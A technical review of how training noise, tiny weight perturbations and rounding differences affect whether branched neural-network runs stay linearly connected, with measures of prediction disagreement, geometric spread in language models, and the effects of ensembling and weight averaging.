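After the stability onset, training noise no longer determines which linearly connected region a network reaches, but it still affects where in that region the network ends up. For ResNet-20 and VGG-16, the final distance between copies made at the onset was more than half the distance the network travels over all of training. It was about a quarter of that distance for ResNet-50 and about half for Inception-v3. Every network on the line between two such copies performed about as well as the copies.

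In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) examined whether many copies trained from one checkpoint end up close to a single line or plane. In every case he examined, the finished copies spread out in *P* − 1 dimensions, the most possible for *P* points. For LeNet he used more than 300 copies and saw no sign that further copies would stop adding dimensions. All the copies started from checkpoints late enough that the network at the centre of the group performed better than the copies around it.

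Because of this property, researchers can combine related networks by averaging their weights. *Model Merging* (2026) points out that merging two networks this way loses no accuracy if they lie in the same linearly connected region. Researchers can also try to align independently trained networks by reordering their hidden units. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) treats this as a separate route to linear connectivity, because those networks share no early training.

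Linearly connected networks may still classify some images differently. Frankle and colleagues counted these differences and found no relationship between their number and the barrier in the full networks. Copies made at initialization disagreed on about as many images as copies made after the onset of stability.

Disagreement between copies followed the barrier more closely in pruned networks. Copies of a heavily pruned ResNet-20 disagreed on about 1,100 of 10,000 test images when the researchers reset the network to initialization, but on only about 350 when they reset it to a stable checkpoint. The stable copies also had a lower error rate, 8.5% compared with 11%, but this explains only part of the reduction.

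Fort and colleagues did find a relationship in full networks. They divided the number of disagreements by the number expected if two networks with the same error rates made their mistakes independently. By this measure, children were more alike the later they spawned, even after the barrier had reached zero. It is unclear why the two teams got different results with the same network design, though they measured disagreement differently. Both found that some disagreement remains within a connected region.

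The absence of a straight low-error path between two networks may be more informative about how they work than its presence. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Lubana and colleagues conjectured that two networks must use different mechanisms if no such path connects them even after reordering their units. They also constructed examples of networks with different mechanisms, connected by a curved low-error path but not a straight one. Even if the conjecture is right, finding a straight path would not prove that two networks use the same mechanism.

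### Replications and the limits of the onset

Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, repeated the branching experiment with ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. They trained each group of networks with the same data order up to a chosen epoch and with different orders afterwards. The average loss on the line between finished networks fell rapidly as the split moved later. The deeper ResNet-110 gave a similar result on CIFAR-100.

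They also measured the curvature along the line, meaning how sharply the loss rises if the weights move away in the steepest direction. The curvature was higher in the middle than at the ends, even for some later splits where the loss no longer showed a barrier. The path between two networks can therefore be level but narrower towards the middle.

Training noise tends to push a network out of such narrow places. In a simple model with Gaussian noise, a network's chance of being at a given point on the path is inversely proportional to the square root of the curvature in each steep direction. If the curvature in 20 directions were twice as high in the middle of the path as at an end, the network would be about 1,000 times less likely to be in the middle, even if the loss were the same at both points.

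Di Carlo and colleagues tested this effect on curved low-loss paths between independently trained networks. They started training at points along a path and repeatedly moved the network back onto it. The network drifted towards the nearest end, and it drifted faster with smaller minibatches and higher learning rates, both of which increase the noise. They did not test copies from a shared checkpoint, but curvature rises similarly between such copies, which suggests that they too would tend to stay apart.

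The stability onset also depends on the training procedure. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) notes that large minibatches, low learning rates and the choice of update rule can counteract training noise. Step 2,000 is therefore the onset for ResNet-20 under one training procedure, and a different procedure could move it. The paper's experiments keep the noise fixed and give the copies different data, so any instability must come from the data.

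More training before the split does not always make the copies more stable when they are then trained on a different task. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) reports experiments on fine-tuning, in which a model already trained on a large collection of text is trained further on a narrower task. The copies started from checkpoints saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps. On two language tasks, QNLI and RTE, copies from the last checkpoint had the largest barriers. Longer initial training did improve stability in small image classifiers. The paper suggests that the language model may have adapted too closely to its original text, making it more sensitive to disturbances during fine-tuning.

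## How small a disturbance separates two training runs

In an ordinary spawning experiment, the copies of a checkpoint receive different training noise at every step after the split. If a barrier separates them at the end, the network may have been very sensitive at the checkpoint, or the noise may have pushed the copies apart over thousands of steps. Kwok, Altıntaş, Raffel and Rolnick distinguished these explanations in *The Butterfly Effect* by disturbing one copy once and then training both in exactly the same way.

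### One disturbance, then identical training

Kwok and colleagues train a network to a chosen step, copy it, and make a small change to the weights of one copy. Both copies then train on the same minibatches with the same augmentation, on hardware set to compute in a fixed order. The two finished networks would be exactly the same without the change to the weights, so any difference must come from that change and how training amplified it.

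The researcher also controls the size of the disturbance. It can be far smaller than training noise, to test a network that has barely begun training, or far larger, to measure how much a stable network can tolerate.

Kwok and colleagues used two kinds of disturbance. A batch disturbance is the gradient on one extra, randomly chosen minibatch of *b* examples:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{batch}} = \frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b} \nabla \ell(x_i, y_i; w_t)$$

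Adding it resembles taking one extra training step, so it moves the network in a direction that training might have taken. A Gaussian disturbance adds an independent random number to each weight, drawn from the same bell-shaped distribution as the initial weights, so it favours no direction.

They rescale either disturbance to a chosen fraction *σ* of the length of the initial weight vector, so *σ* = 0.01 means 1% of that length. They measure barriers as the rise in training loss, whereas Frankle and colleagues use test error, so the barrier heights are not comparable.

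### From one weight to a tenth of the network

The main experiment used a ResNet-20 with about a million weights, trained on CIFAR-10 for 25,000 steps. At initialization, a batch disturbance with *σ* = 0.0001 produced a large barrier. Kwok and colleagues then disturbed fewer and fewer weights. Changing a single weight by about 0.01% of its typical initial size still produced a barrier, although the change was well below the noise that hardware normally adds.

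This extreme sensitivity did not last. The same disturbances produced much smaller barriers when applied at step 125, 0.5% of the way through training, while the learning rate was still rising from its low starting value. Halfway through training, only disturbances of about 10% of the initial size produced any barrier.

Stability therefore keeps increasing after the point at which spawning first detects it, and a disturbance larger than training noise can still separate copies made after that point. A single disturbance the size of one step's training noise produced lower barriers than ordinary spawning, in which the noise continues.

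At initialization, both kinds of disturbance produced high barriers, though the network tolerated Gaussian ones somewhat better. The direction of the disturbance mattered more later in training, so a checkpoint that is stable to training noise may respond differently to another kind of disturbance of the same size.

Yunis also applied random disturbances during training to the parts of each weight matrix that would later become its strongest components. Larger disturbances led to higher barriers between the finished networks, and as the barriers rose, the networks also stopped agreeing on those components. This suggests that early training settles the strongest components, although the disturbances could have caused the two effects separately.

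### Warm-up, width and other training settings

Most training programs begin with a warm-up, raising the learning rate from a low value over the first steps. Extending the warm-up from 2% to 20% of training made ResNet-20 more stable. Using fewer but wider layers, with a similar number of weights, improved stability more than any other single change Kwok and colleagues tried. Combining the two helped further, but disturbances at initialization still produced barriers.

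Adam, a widely used update rule that adjusts each weight's step size separately, made training less stable than ordinary stochastic gradient descent did.

The paper contradicts itself on two other settings. According to its main text, stability increases with larger minibatches and decreases with weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. An appendix reports the opposite for both. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* notes that large minibatches counteract training noise. A gradient averaged over more examples is less noisy, so spawned copies receive smaller disturbances. This does not resolve the contradiction, because in the experiment by Kwok and colleagues the disturbance has a fixed size and both copies see the same minibatches. The effects of both settings remain unclear.

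### Fine-tuning a pretrained network

Networks that had already learned one task were usually much more stable when trained on another. Kwok and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, then disturbed it at the start of fine-tuning on CIFAR-10. When fine-tuning started from late checkpoints, disturbances of up to 1% produced barriers that rounded to zero.

The copies' weights nevertheless moved apart, as they do under training noise after the stability onset. Without a disturbance, the distance between the copies would have been exactly zero. After fine-tuning from the latest checkpoint, it was 39.41 for a disturbance of *σ* = 0.00001 and 39.46 for one a hundred times larger.

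Longer pretraining sometimes made models less stable. Kwok and colleagues found this with BERT language models on two tasks, and with OLMo-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, on school mathematics problems. They started the OLMo-1B runs from checkpoints taken after 4 billion, 1.5 trillion and 3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and the later checkpoints led to higher barriers. In image classification, a vision transformer with an extra round of training on ImageNet had barriers about ten times as high as a model of the same size without it.

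These comparisons used only two runs per setting, and the vision transformers may have differed in more than training length. Lower stability also does not imply lower accuracy. The last BERT checkpoint was least stable on QNLI and one other task, yet it reached 91% accuracy on QNLI, compared with 84% for the earliest checkpoint.

Kwok and colleagues suggest that the last BERT checkpoint had adapted too closely to its original text. As evidence, they note that it was less accurate on these tasks before fine-tuning, scoring 44% on QNLI compared with 54% for the earliest checkpoint. QNLI has only two possible answers, so both scores are close to chance and offer little support for the explanation.

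### Whether the units have only changed places

A barrier may separate two networks that compute the same function but order their hidden units differently. Suppose each network has two hidden units, each with two incoming weights. In one network, the units have weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), and in the other they have (0, 1) and (1, 0). Halfway between the networks, both units have weights (0.5, 0.5). Averaging has removed the distinction between the units, although the original networks differed only in the order of their units.

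Permutation alignment tries to undo such differences before measuring the barrier. To reorder the units of layer *i*, a program changes the layer's weights *W*ᵢ and its constants *b*ᵢ as follows:

$$W_i' = P_i\,W_i\,P_{i-1}^{\mathsf T}, \qquad b_i' = P_i\,b_i$$

The matrix *P*ᵢ puts the layer's units in their new order. The matrix on the right rearranges their incoming connections to match the new order of the previous layer. The inputs and final outputs stay in their original order.

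Finding the right order is difficult because even a layer of 32 units has about 2.6 × 10³⁵ possible orders. Weight matching searches for an order that brings the two networks' weights close together. Activation matching compares how the units respond to the training images. Both methods find good solutions but do not guarantee the best one.

In *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024) trained VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-10 from different initial weights. Aligning the units lowered the error barrier between the networks from around 70 percentage points to between 3 and 8, so most of the barrier came from the order of the units.

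Weight matching did not lower the barriers between the disturbed copies of ResNet-20. Kwok and colleagues conclude that the copies had probably learned different functions. They argue that if the method can align networks that started from different weights, it should also align networks that started almost identical.

As further evidence, they compared the networks' internal outputs on 1,000 images, using a measure that ignores the order of the units. Earlier and larger disturbances made the internal outputs less similar, and reordering the units cannot explain this. However, copies with no barrier between them also differed somewhat by this measure, so a difference in internal outputs does not by itself explain a barrier.

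The failure of weight matching is weaker evidence, because the program may have missed an order that works. Sharma and colleagues found that weight matching could not align partly trained networks before about epoch 80, even though the order it found at the end of training also worked for nearly all the earlier checkpoints. It could have failed on the ResNet-20 copies for the same reason, since they trained for about 64 epochs and, according to Kwok and colleagues, had not fully converged. However, the two experiments used different networks and schedules, so epoch 80 is not a general threshold.

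### One-bit changes and rounding errors

In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) had earlier tested the smallest change a computer can make to a weight. They trained a ResNet-14 on CIFAR-10 twice, with everything identical except the last binary digit of one initial weight. Such a change might turn −0.0066514308 into −0.0066514313.

The two networks' accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points after one epoch, 2.33 after two and 10.42 after three. By the end they were almost equal again, at 90.0% and 90.12%.

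Summers and Dinneen then trained 100 networks for each source of randomness, holding the others fixed:

| What differed between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy (percentage points) | Test images on which two networks disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Data order | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Augmentation | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Order of computation on the graphics processor | 0.22 | 10.5% |
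| All of the above | 0.26 | 10.7% |
| One bit of one initial weight | 0.21 | 10.6% |

The results suggest that training amplifies any difference, however small, until the variation reaches a similar level. Combining the sources did not increase the variation, as it should have if each had a separate effect. A one-bit change had a smaller effect on networks trained on MNIST digits, where pairs disagreed on 0.30% of images, compared with 0.56% when all the sources varied. In a linear model, which has no hidden layers, a one-bit change altered no test predictions.

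Summers and Dinneen also trained networks identically at first and introduced noise later. Accuracy varied nearly as much when the noise began after 50 of 500 epochs as when it began at the start. This does not necessarily conflict with the sharp early fall in barriers that Kwok and colleagues found, because accuracy can vary between networks in the same connected region. Summers and Dinneen also let the noise continue, whereas Kwok and colleagues applied a single disturbance.

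Ordinary hardware produces disturbances larger than one bit, because a graphics processor may add the same numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, adding 0.4 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

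Training runs with the same seed can still add numbers in different orders, which can change the rounding. *Forking* (2026) reports same-seed runs of a language model whose losses already differed slightly at the second step. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) reports an experiment that changed only how the hardware grouped its calculations during reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful outputs. The gradients would have been identical with exact arithmetic, but the rounding differences grew into large differences in behaviour. Five repetitions with unchanged grouping gave identical results.

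Forcing a fixed order of computation slowed the relevant operations by about 15% in Summers and Dinneen's test. The deterministic mode of PyTorch, a common training library, guarantees repeatable results only for one release on one platform, according to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026). *OPEN-1B* (2026) notes that a run may repeat perfectly on one model of graphics processor but differ on another. A branching experiment that starts near initialization therefore needs matching hardware, software and seeds, or rounding differences alone may separate the copies.

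### Why simple exponential growth does not fit

The title of *The Butterfly Effect* refers to chaos, in which small differences grow exponentially. In a simple model of gradient descent, each step multiplies a small displacement along a direction of curvature *h* by 1 − *ηh*, where *η* is the learning rate. If *h* = −1, so that the loss curves downwards, and *η* = 0.1, the displacement grows by 10% per step and is nearly 14,000 times larger after 100 steps. It can also grow if the loss curves upwards so sharply that each step overshoots the minimum by more than the displacement before that step.

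If the growth rate stayed constant, the distance between two copies would be

$$\lVert w_t' - w_t \rVert \approx \lVert \varepsilon \rVert\, e^{\lambda t}$$

Here *ε* is the initial disturbance, *t* the number of steps since it, and *λ* the growth rate. The distance should therefore grow exponentially, and a disturbance ten times larger should produce ten times the distance. But Kwok and colleagues found that neither the distance nor the barrier grew exponentially during training, and that the curves for disturbances of different sizes were almost indistinguishable.

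This rules out the simple model for training as a whole, but not a short burst of exponential growth at the beginning. *Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training* (2024) notes that the distance between two nearby runs reaches its limit in a finite time, because the runs stay within a region of limited size. If the distance doubled every five steps, a disturbance 1,000 times smaller than another would produce the same distance only about 50 steps later. On a graph covering 25,000 steps, the two curves would look nearly the same.

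Other experiments did find signs of chaos. *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks* (2025) shows in a simple model that gradient descent can be chaotic at high learning rates. A follow-up, *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2026), reports that networks reached 90% accuracy fastest at a learning rate where, for almost every starting point, nearby runs separated exponentially.

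Ly and Gong (2025), in *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility*, proposed a different explanation. The basin of an outcome is the set of initial weights that lead to it. Ly and Gong suggest that the basins are riddled, meaning that arbitrarily close to any starting point that leads to one outcome there are others that lead to a different one. They tested this by measuring the share *f* of starting points for which a disturbance of size *ε* changed the outcome:

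$$f(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^{\phi}$$

In a network with four weights, Ly and Gong measured an exponent *φ* of 0.08, so the disturbance would have to be about 5,800 times smaller to halve the share of changed outcomes. If *φ* were 1, halving the disturbance would be enough.

They found an even flatter relationship in a VGG-12 trained on MNIST digits with half the labels corrupted. They defined its outcome as the set of units in the last hidden layer that training had switched off. The exponent was 0.000 ± 0.002 for disturbances spanning ten orders of magnitude. The result was the same with fixed-order arithmetic, so accumulated rounding noise did not cause it.

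Fast exponential growth that soon levels off could produce a similarly flat relationship over a limited range of disturbance sizes. Ly and Gong therefore describe their measurements in deep networks as consistent with riddled basins, not as proof of them. The measurements also concern disturbances at initialization, so they do not contradict the finding that ResNet-20 becomes more stable later in training.

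### Sensitive moments in language-model training

Sensitivity does not have to fall steadily from the start of training. In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested a language model with 77 million weights at ten points during 5,000 training steps. As in the image experiments, they disturbed one of two copies and then trained both on the same data.

After a disturbance of about one part in 100,000 at step 2,000, two copies of the model trained for another 1,000 steps disagreed on the most likely next token about 27% of the time. When a disturbance of that size was made at step 4,000, the copies disagreed 1–1.5% of the time after the same amount of further training. The two copies' average losses remained close in both cases.

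In runs from two other seeds, Liu and colleagues found the most sensitive checkpoints at steps 1,500 and 3,500. The runs therefore became stable at different times, and much later than the first 0.5% of training. But they did not report error barriers, so the copies may have moved apart within a connected region. The effect was also much smaller in an OLMo model with about 1.5 billion weights, whose copies disagreed on about 2.3% of tokens.

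The model's next update depended on the state of its optimizer, Adam, as well as on its weights. Adam computes each update from running averages of past gradients and of their squares. Disturbing either set of averages while leaving the weights unchanged separated the updates about as much as disturbing the weights did. These averages are a hidden variable to a researcher who looks only at the weights.

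### Why separated runs stay apart

Curved paths of low loss often connect networks that ended up in different regions. Training noise could carry a network along such a path, but networks tend to stay where they are. Di Carlo and colleagues attribute this to higher curvature in the middle of the path, and they call the resulting obstacle an entropic barrier. The term comes from physics, where entropic forces come from random motion instead of a difference in energy.

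The search for these paths starts with a series of networks on the straight line between two trained ones. A program then moves each intermediate network towards lower loss while keeping it linked to its neighbours, and adds more networks wherever the loss is still high.

A model with two coordinates shows how curvature can produce a force along a level path. Let *y* be the position along the path and *x* the distance to one side of it, and suppose the loss is

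$$L(x,y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,g(y)\,x^2$$

On the path itself, *x* is zero and so is the loss, which means that nothing pushes the network forwards or backwards. But noise keeps knocking the network sideways, and a sideways displacement raises the loss more where the curvature *g* is high. The gradient then pushes the network towards positions with lower curvature. If *T* is the strength of the noise, *x*² averages *T*/*g*, and the average force along the path is

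$$F(y) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,g'(y)\,\langle x^2\rangle = -\frac{T}{2}\,\frac{g'(y)}{g(y)}$$

The paper's formula omits the factor ½, which affects the force's strength but not its direction. Without noise, *T* is zero and the force disappears. In training, *T* is roughly proportional to the learning rate divided by the minibatch size, which fits the faster drift that Di Carlo and colleagues observed with high learning rates and small minibatches.

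In one experiment, the network drifted to the end of the path even though the loss was slightly higher there. Adam and a version of gradient descent with momentum, which carries over part of each previous update, responded to the curvature more strongly than plain gradient descent did.

Di Carlo and colleagues had to move the network back onto the path every 15 steps to measure the drift, because otherwise it left the path. The experiment therefore shows that noise can push a network along the path towards an end, but it does not show that a network trained without these corrections would return there.

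Di Carlo and colleagues compared how much the loss and the curvature varied along the straight line between trained networks that had branched from a shared checkpoint. The loss varied more when the networks had split early, and the curvature varied more when they had split late. The team infers that loss barriers matter more early in training and entropic barriers matter more later. But the team compared ratios of two different quantities, which do not show how strongly each kind of barrier holds a network in place. Many other low-loss paths may also exist, and the curvature may rise less along some of them than along the paths the team examined.

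## How far the predictions of branched runs disagree

Linearly connected runs can still give different answers, so researchers also compare their predictions directly.

The share of test examples on which two networks choose different labels depends partly on accuracy, since two networks that are nearly always right have few chances to differ. To correct for this, Fort and colleagues divide it by the share expected from independent mistakes:

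$$d_0 = p(1-p') + p'(1-p) + pp'\,\frac{K-2}{K-1}$$

Here *p* and *p′* are the two error rates and *K* is the number of classes. The first two terms cover examples that only one network gets wrong, and the last covers examples that both get wrong but label differently. With ten classes and error rates of 10%, *d*₀ is 18.9%. The networks that Summers and Dinneen trained were about 90% accurate and disagreed on about 10.6% of images. That gives a score of roughly 0.56 on this scale, where 1 means unrelated mistakes.

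### Geometric spread

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, and two models can favour the same token with very different confidence, which we would miss by comparing only their top choices. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, use a measure called geometric spread, which is the average loss of the models minus the loss of their pooled prediction.

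A model's loss on a token is −log *q*(*y*), where *q*(*y*) is the probability it gave to the token *y* that actually came next. To pool *S* models, the researcher takes the geometric mean of their probabilities for each token, then divides by the sum *Z* of these means so that the results add up to 1:

$$q_{\text{pool}}(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\prod_{s=1}^{S} q_s(y)^{1/S}$$

Suppose the only possible tokens are A and B, and two models give A probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4. Losses are in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

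| | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability from the first model | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Probability from the second model | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Geometric mean | 0.566 | 0.346 |
| Pooled probability (mean divided by 0.912) | 0.620 | 0.380 |
| Average loss of the two models if this token occurs | 0.570 | 1.060 |
| Loss of the pool if this token occurs | 0.478 | 0.968 |
| Spread | 0.092 | 0.092 |

The spread is 0.092 nats whichever token occurs. Subtracting one loss from the other cancels the token's probabilities and leaves −log *Z*, so researchers can compute the spread for any context without knowing which token occurs. If the pool instead used an ordinary average of the probabilities, it would give A a probability of 0.6, and the reduction in loss would be 0.059 nats if A occurred and 0.144 nats if B did.

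*A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) uses the type of loss to derive the rule for pooling predictions. The rule is the ordinary average for squared error and the normalized geometric mean for KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

A spread of zero means that the models agree, but their predictions may still be wrong. If both give the right token a probability of 0.1, the spread is zero but the loss is high.

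### One parent, four branches and an independent run

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used this measure to find out how much less two runs disagree when they share the first part of their training. They trained small language models that read text one byte at a time, which in English is nearly always one character. The models had between 0.79 million and 170 million weights, and the text came from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages.

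At each model size, the researchers trained a parent run at a constant learning rate after a short warm-up and saved it after 1, 5, 25 and 125 bytes of text per weight. Every run ended at 200 bytes per weight, so the four branch points fall at 0.5%, 2.5%, 12.5% and 62.5% of training. The learning rate fell to zero over the last 20% of training.

Each branch started from the parent's weights and the running averages of the parent's optimizer, with no new warm-up. It trained on the same remaining text as the parent, but in a different order. The researchers shuffled this text in blocks so that parent and branch had covered the same material at each comparison.

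As a yardstick, another run started from different initial weights and used its own data order throughout. The retained share *R* is the spread between parent and branch divided by the spread between parent and independent run:

| Weights (millions) | Spread of the independent pair | *R* after sharing 0.5% | 2.5% | 12.5% | 62.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.79 | 76.7 | 1.043 | 0.971 | 0.722 | 0.281 |
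| 2.65 | 60.7 | 0.899 | 0.837 | 0.659 | 0.247 |
| 6.29 | 51.2 | 0.949 | 0.885 | 0.700 | 0.284 |
| 21.2 | 43.9 | 0.944 | 0.866 | 0.687 | 0.307 |
| 50.3 | 40.0 | 0.926 | 0.846 | 0.678 | 0.318 |
| 170 | 34.1 | 0.905 | 0.830 | 0.688 | 0.383 |

(Spreads are in thousandths of a bit per byte on held-out FineWeb-Edu text. They are doubled, because two models show on average only half of the variation in a large population of models. The doubling cancels in *R*.)

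A power law summarizes the share of the spread that is lost when a pair shares the first *b* bytes per weight out of a total of *T*:

$$1 - R \approx 0.857\left(\frac{b}{T}\right)^{0.445}$$

This version comes from tests on web pages collected in August 2026. It predicts that doubling the shared part of training increases the lost share by about 36%, and that a pair that separates halfway through loses 63% of the spread. On the FineWeb-Edu text, the constant is 0.846 and the exponent is 0.467. Both exponents are close to ½, so Ravanbakhsh and colleagues describe the relationship as an approximate square-root law.

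The formula covers branch points from 0.5% to 62.5% of training and cannot hold up to 100%. Two runs that share all their training are identical, so the spread between them must fall by 100%, but the formula gives 86%. The fit also leaves out the smallest model, whose earliest branch differed from its parent slightly more than the independent run did.

The exponent is less certain than it appears from the fit. It was estimated from 20 measurements across five model sizes, but each size had only one parent, one independent run and one branch per branch point. An unusual independent run would shift all four values of *R* for that size. The formula also leaves out model size, although at the latest branch point the 170-million-weight model kept 38% of the spread and the 2.65-million-weight model only 25%. In further checks with shorter training, the lost share depended on *b* and *T* separately,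 not just on their ratio.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues suggest using the law to estimate how much independent runs disagree from a branched pair, which takes less compute to train. The estimate is the pair's spread divided by the predicted *R*. They have not tested this method, and for late branches it would be sensitive to small errors in the predicted *R*. If the true *R* were 0.25 and the law predicted 0.30, the estimate would be 17% too low.

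### Gradual loss of disagreement and a single stability onset

The error barrier stays near zero for runs branched after the stability onset, whereas geometric spread shrinks steadily as the branch point moves later. These results are compatible because the barrier shows only whether two runs end in the same connected region, and that region contains many networks with different predictions.

In the image classifiers of Fort and colleagues, children's predictions also kept growing more alike after the barrier had disappeared. In that experiment, parents and children trained at a constant learning rate for 200 epochs, until the distance between children had stabilized, so the researchers rule out late reductions in the learning rate and too little training time as explanations. Elsewhere, however, the paper describes the final distances in a constant-rate experiment as level after the early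 drop, so the continued decline is less certain than the disappearance of the barrier.

In the language models, a late branch has less time to diverge because every run ends at the same point. To estimate how much this alone could explain, suppose every training step moved a network's predictions by a random amount of the same typical size. The average squared distance between two runs would grow in proportion to the steps since they separated. Geometric spread is roughly proportional to that squared distance when predictions are close, so the lost share would equal *b*/*T*.

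If every training step contributed equally to the final disagreement, branching after 62.5% of training would reduce it by 62.5%, close to the measured 62–75%. Branching after 12.5% would reduce it by 12.5%, but the measured reduction was 28–34%, so early training contributes more than its share. This fits the high sensitivity of networks early in training, although the falling learning rate at the end of each run also reduces the effect of late steps.

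Runs with very similar weights can still make different predictions. At the latest branch point, the final weights of parent and branch had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97, yet the spread in their predictions was still between a quarter and two-fifths of that between independent runs. At the earliest branch point, the weight correlations were only 0.37 to 0.58.

### What a fair branch must save

A branching experiment is fair if the branches differ only in what the researcher meant to change. Losing or resetting any part of the checkpoint can add another difference:

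- The weights themselves, including any running statistics that the network uses to scale its internal values.
- The optimizer's state. A branch that restarts with empty running averages receives an extra disturbance, even if its weights are exact.
- The position in the learning-rate schedule. A branch with a new warm-up or a shorter final decay may differ from its parent for that reason alone.
- The position in the data. A branch that starts again from the beginning sees some examples twice and may miss others, which changes the content of its training as well as the order.
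- The state of the random number generators, which lets the researcher change one source of randomness at a time.

Public checkpoints often come from runs in which the learning rate declines over the whole run. A checkpoint from the middle of such a run has not had a final decay, so comparing it with a finished model mixes the effect of training length with the effect of the decay. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues avoided this by keeping the parent's learning rate constant and giving each training length its own decay.

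*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes a branch from OLMo 2 1B, a public model trained by the research institute AI2. The researchers inserted chosen documents into the last stage of training, which has 23,852 updates. They started from the released checkpoint with its optimizer state, reconstructed the official data order, and used AI2's finished run as the control. They checked inserted and unchanged text before training and whenever they resumed it, and an independent audit followed. Another official run, on the same data in a different order, was a further reference.

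Even a careful rerun may not reproduce the original result exactly. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues reran four of their parent runs from the last branch point, the final losses differed from the saved ones by up to 0.26 thousandths of a bit per byte. That difference is small compared with the spread between parent and branch, but large enough to matter when measuring small effects.

They tested LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices instead. Pairs of LoRA branches kept 9–18% of the independent spread, compared with 25–38% for ordinary branches from the same checkpoints. But the LoRA runs also started with an empty optimizer state and a new warm-up, so the experiment does not show how much of the difference comes from training fewer weights.

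### Ensembles of branches

An ensemble combines the predictions of several networks. With geometric pooling, its advantage over the average member is exactly the spread, so the advantage is smaller when the combined branches agree more.

In a language model with 2.76 million weights, two runs that shared 62.5% of their training had the same average loss as two independent runs, 1.542 bits per byte. Pooling each pair's predictions reduced the loss to 1.535 for the branched pair and 1.512 for the independent pair, so the independent pair gained about four times as much.

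Sharing the first 62.5% of training saves 31% of the computation for a pair and, according to the power law, loses about 70% of the benefit. Sharing the first 12.5% saves only 6% and loses about a third. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also tried rewarding a late branch for disagreeing with its parent. At four model sizes, this multiplied the spread by 2.3 to 2.7, but the members' average loss rose by almost as much as the spread, so the ensembles hardly improved.

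Runs that share only their initialization lose much less of the benefit of ensembling. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) compared ensembles of 300-million-parameter language models that differed in initial weights, data order, or both. Varying either one alone provided most of the benefit, and varying data order helped slightly more than varying initial weights.

*Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* found a similar drawback for linearly connected image classifiers. The two networks in each pair started from the same initial weights and trained on separate halves of CIFAR-10. The ensembles from these pairs included networks with weights on the line between those of the two trained networks. Other ensembles combined networks that started from different initial weights.

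| Network | Same wrong answer, connected | Same wrong answer, different seeds | Ensemble accuracy, connected | Ensemble accuracy, different seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-22 | 19.7% | 10.5% | 72.2% | 78.2% |
| VGG-11 | 19.6% | 11.2% | 72.9% | 78.0% |
| One hidden layer | 24.5% | 18.5% | 52.4% | 53.8% |

Connected ResNet and VGG networks gave the same wrong answer nearly twice as often as unconnected ones, and their ensembles were five to six percentage points less accurate. These networks shared only their initial weights and saw different images, so they were not late branches. Networks on the line between two connected networks can be less accurate than the two at its ends, which may account for part of the gap.

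### Averaging the weights of branches

An ensemble runs every member for each prediction. Averaging the members' weights instead produces a single network, which takes no more compute to run than one member. *Model soups* (2022) reported that weight averaging improved the accuracy of fine-tuned models, and researchers now call such an average a soup.

Geometric pooling helps explain when a soup should work. A network gives each token a score before computing probabilities. If these scores change linearly as the weights move from one branch to the other, the soup's scores are the averages of the two branches' scores, and its prediction is exactly their geometric pool. The soup's loss is then lower than the branches' average loss by the full spread. This condition fails when branches separate too early. It holds when they separate very late, but the spread is then small, so the soup improves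 little on the branches.

*FLMNet* (2026) describes branches that separated too early. Two networks that predict clicks on advertisements started from the same initial weights and saw the same data in different orders. Accuracy was the probability of ranking a clicked advertisement above an unclicked one. The network halfway between the two scored 0.012 lower than the weaker one. For two networks with different seeds, the drop was 0.049. Each figure comes from a single pair.

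In a language model for mathematics, averaging the weights of late branches gave better results than the best single branch. Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues (2026), in *Limite 1B*, trained a base model on about 237 billion tokens, then trained three branches on about 6 billion more, with different data orders and learning rates. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the branches scored between 64.0% and 67.4%, and the averaged model, or soup, scored 68.4%. The soup's lead over the best branch is only five problems and could be chance. When prompted to reason first, the best branch scored 74.6% and the soup 80.2%, which is stronger evidence that averaging helped.

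When answering without reasoning, the same soup scored 17 percentage points below the base model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Prignano and colleagues suspect the example problems in the prompt suited this test poorly. They did not report the three branches' scores on it, so the drop could come from the extra training rather than from averaging.

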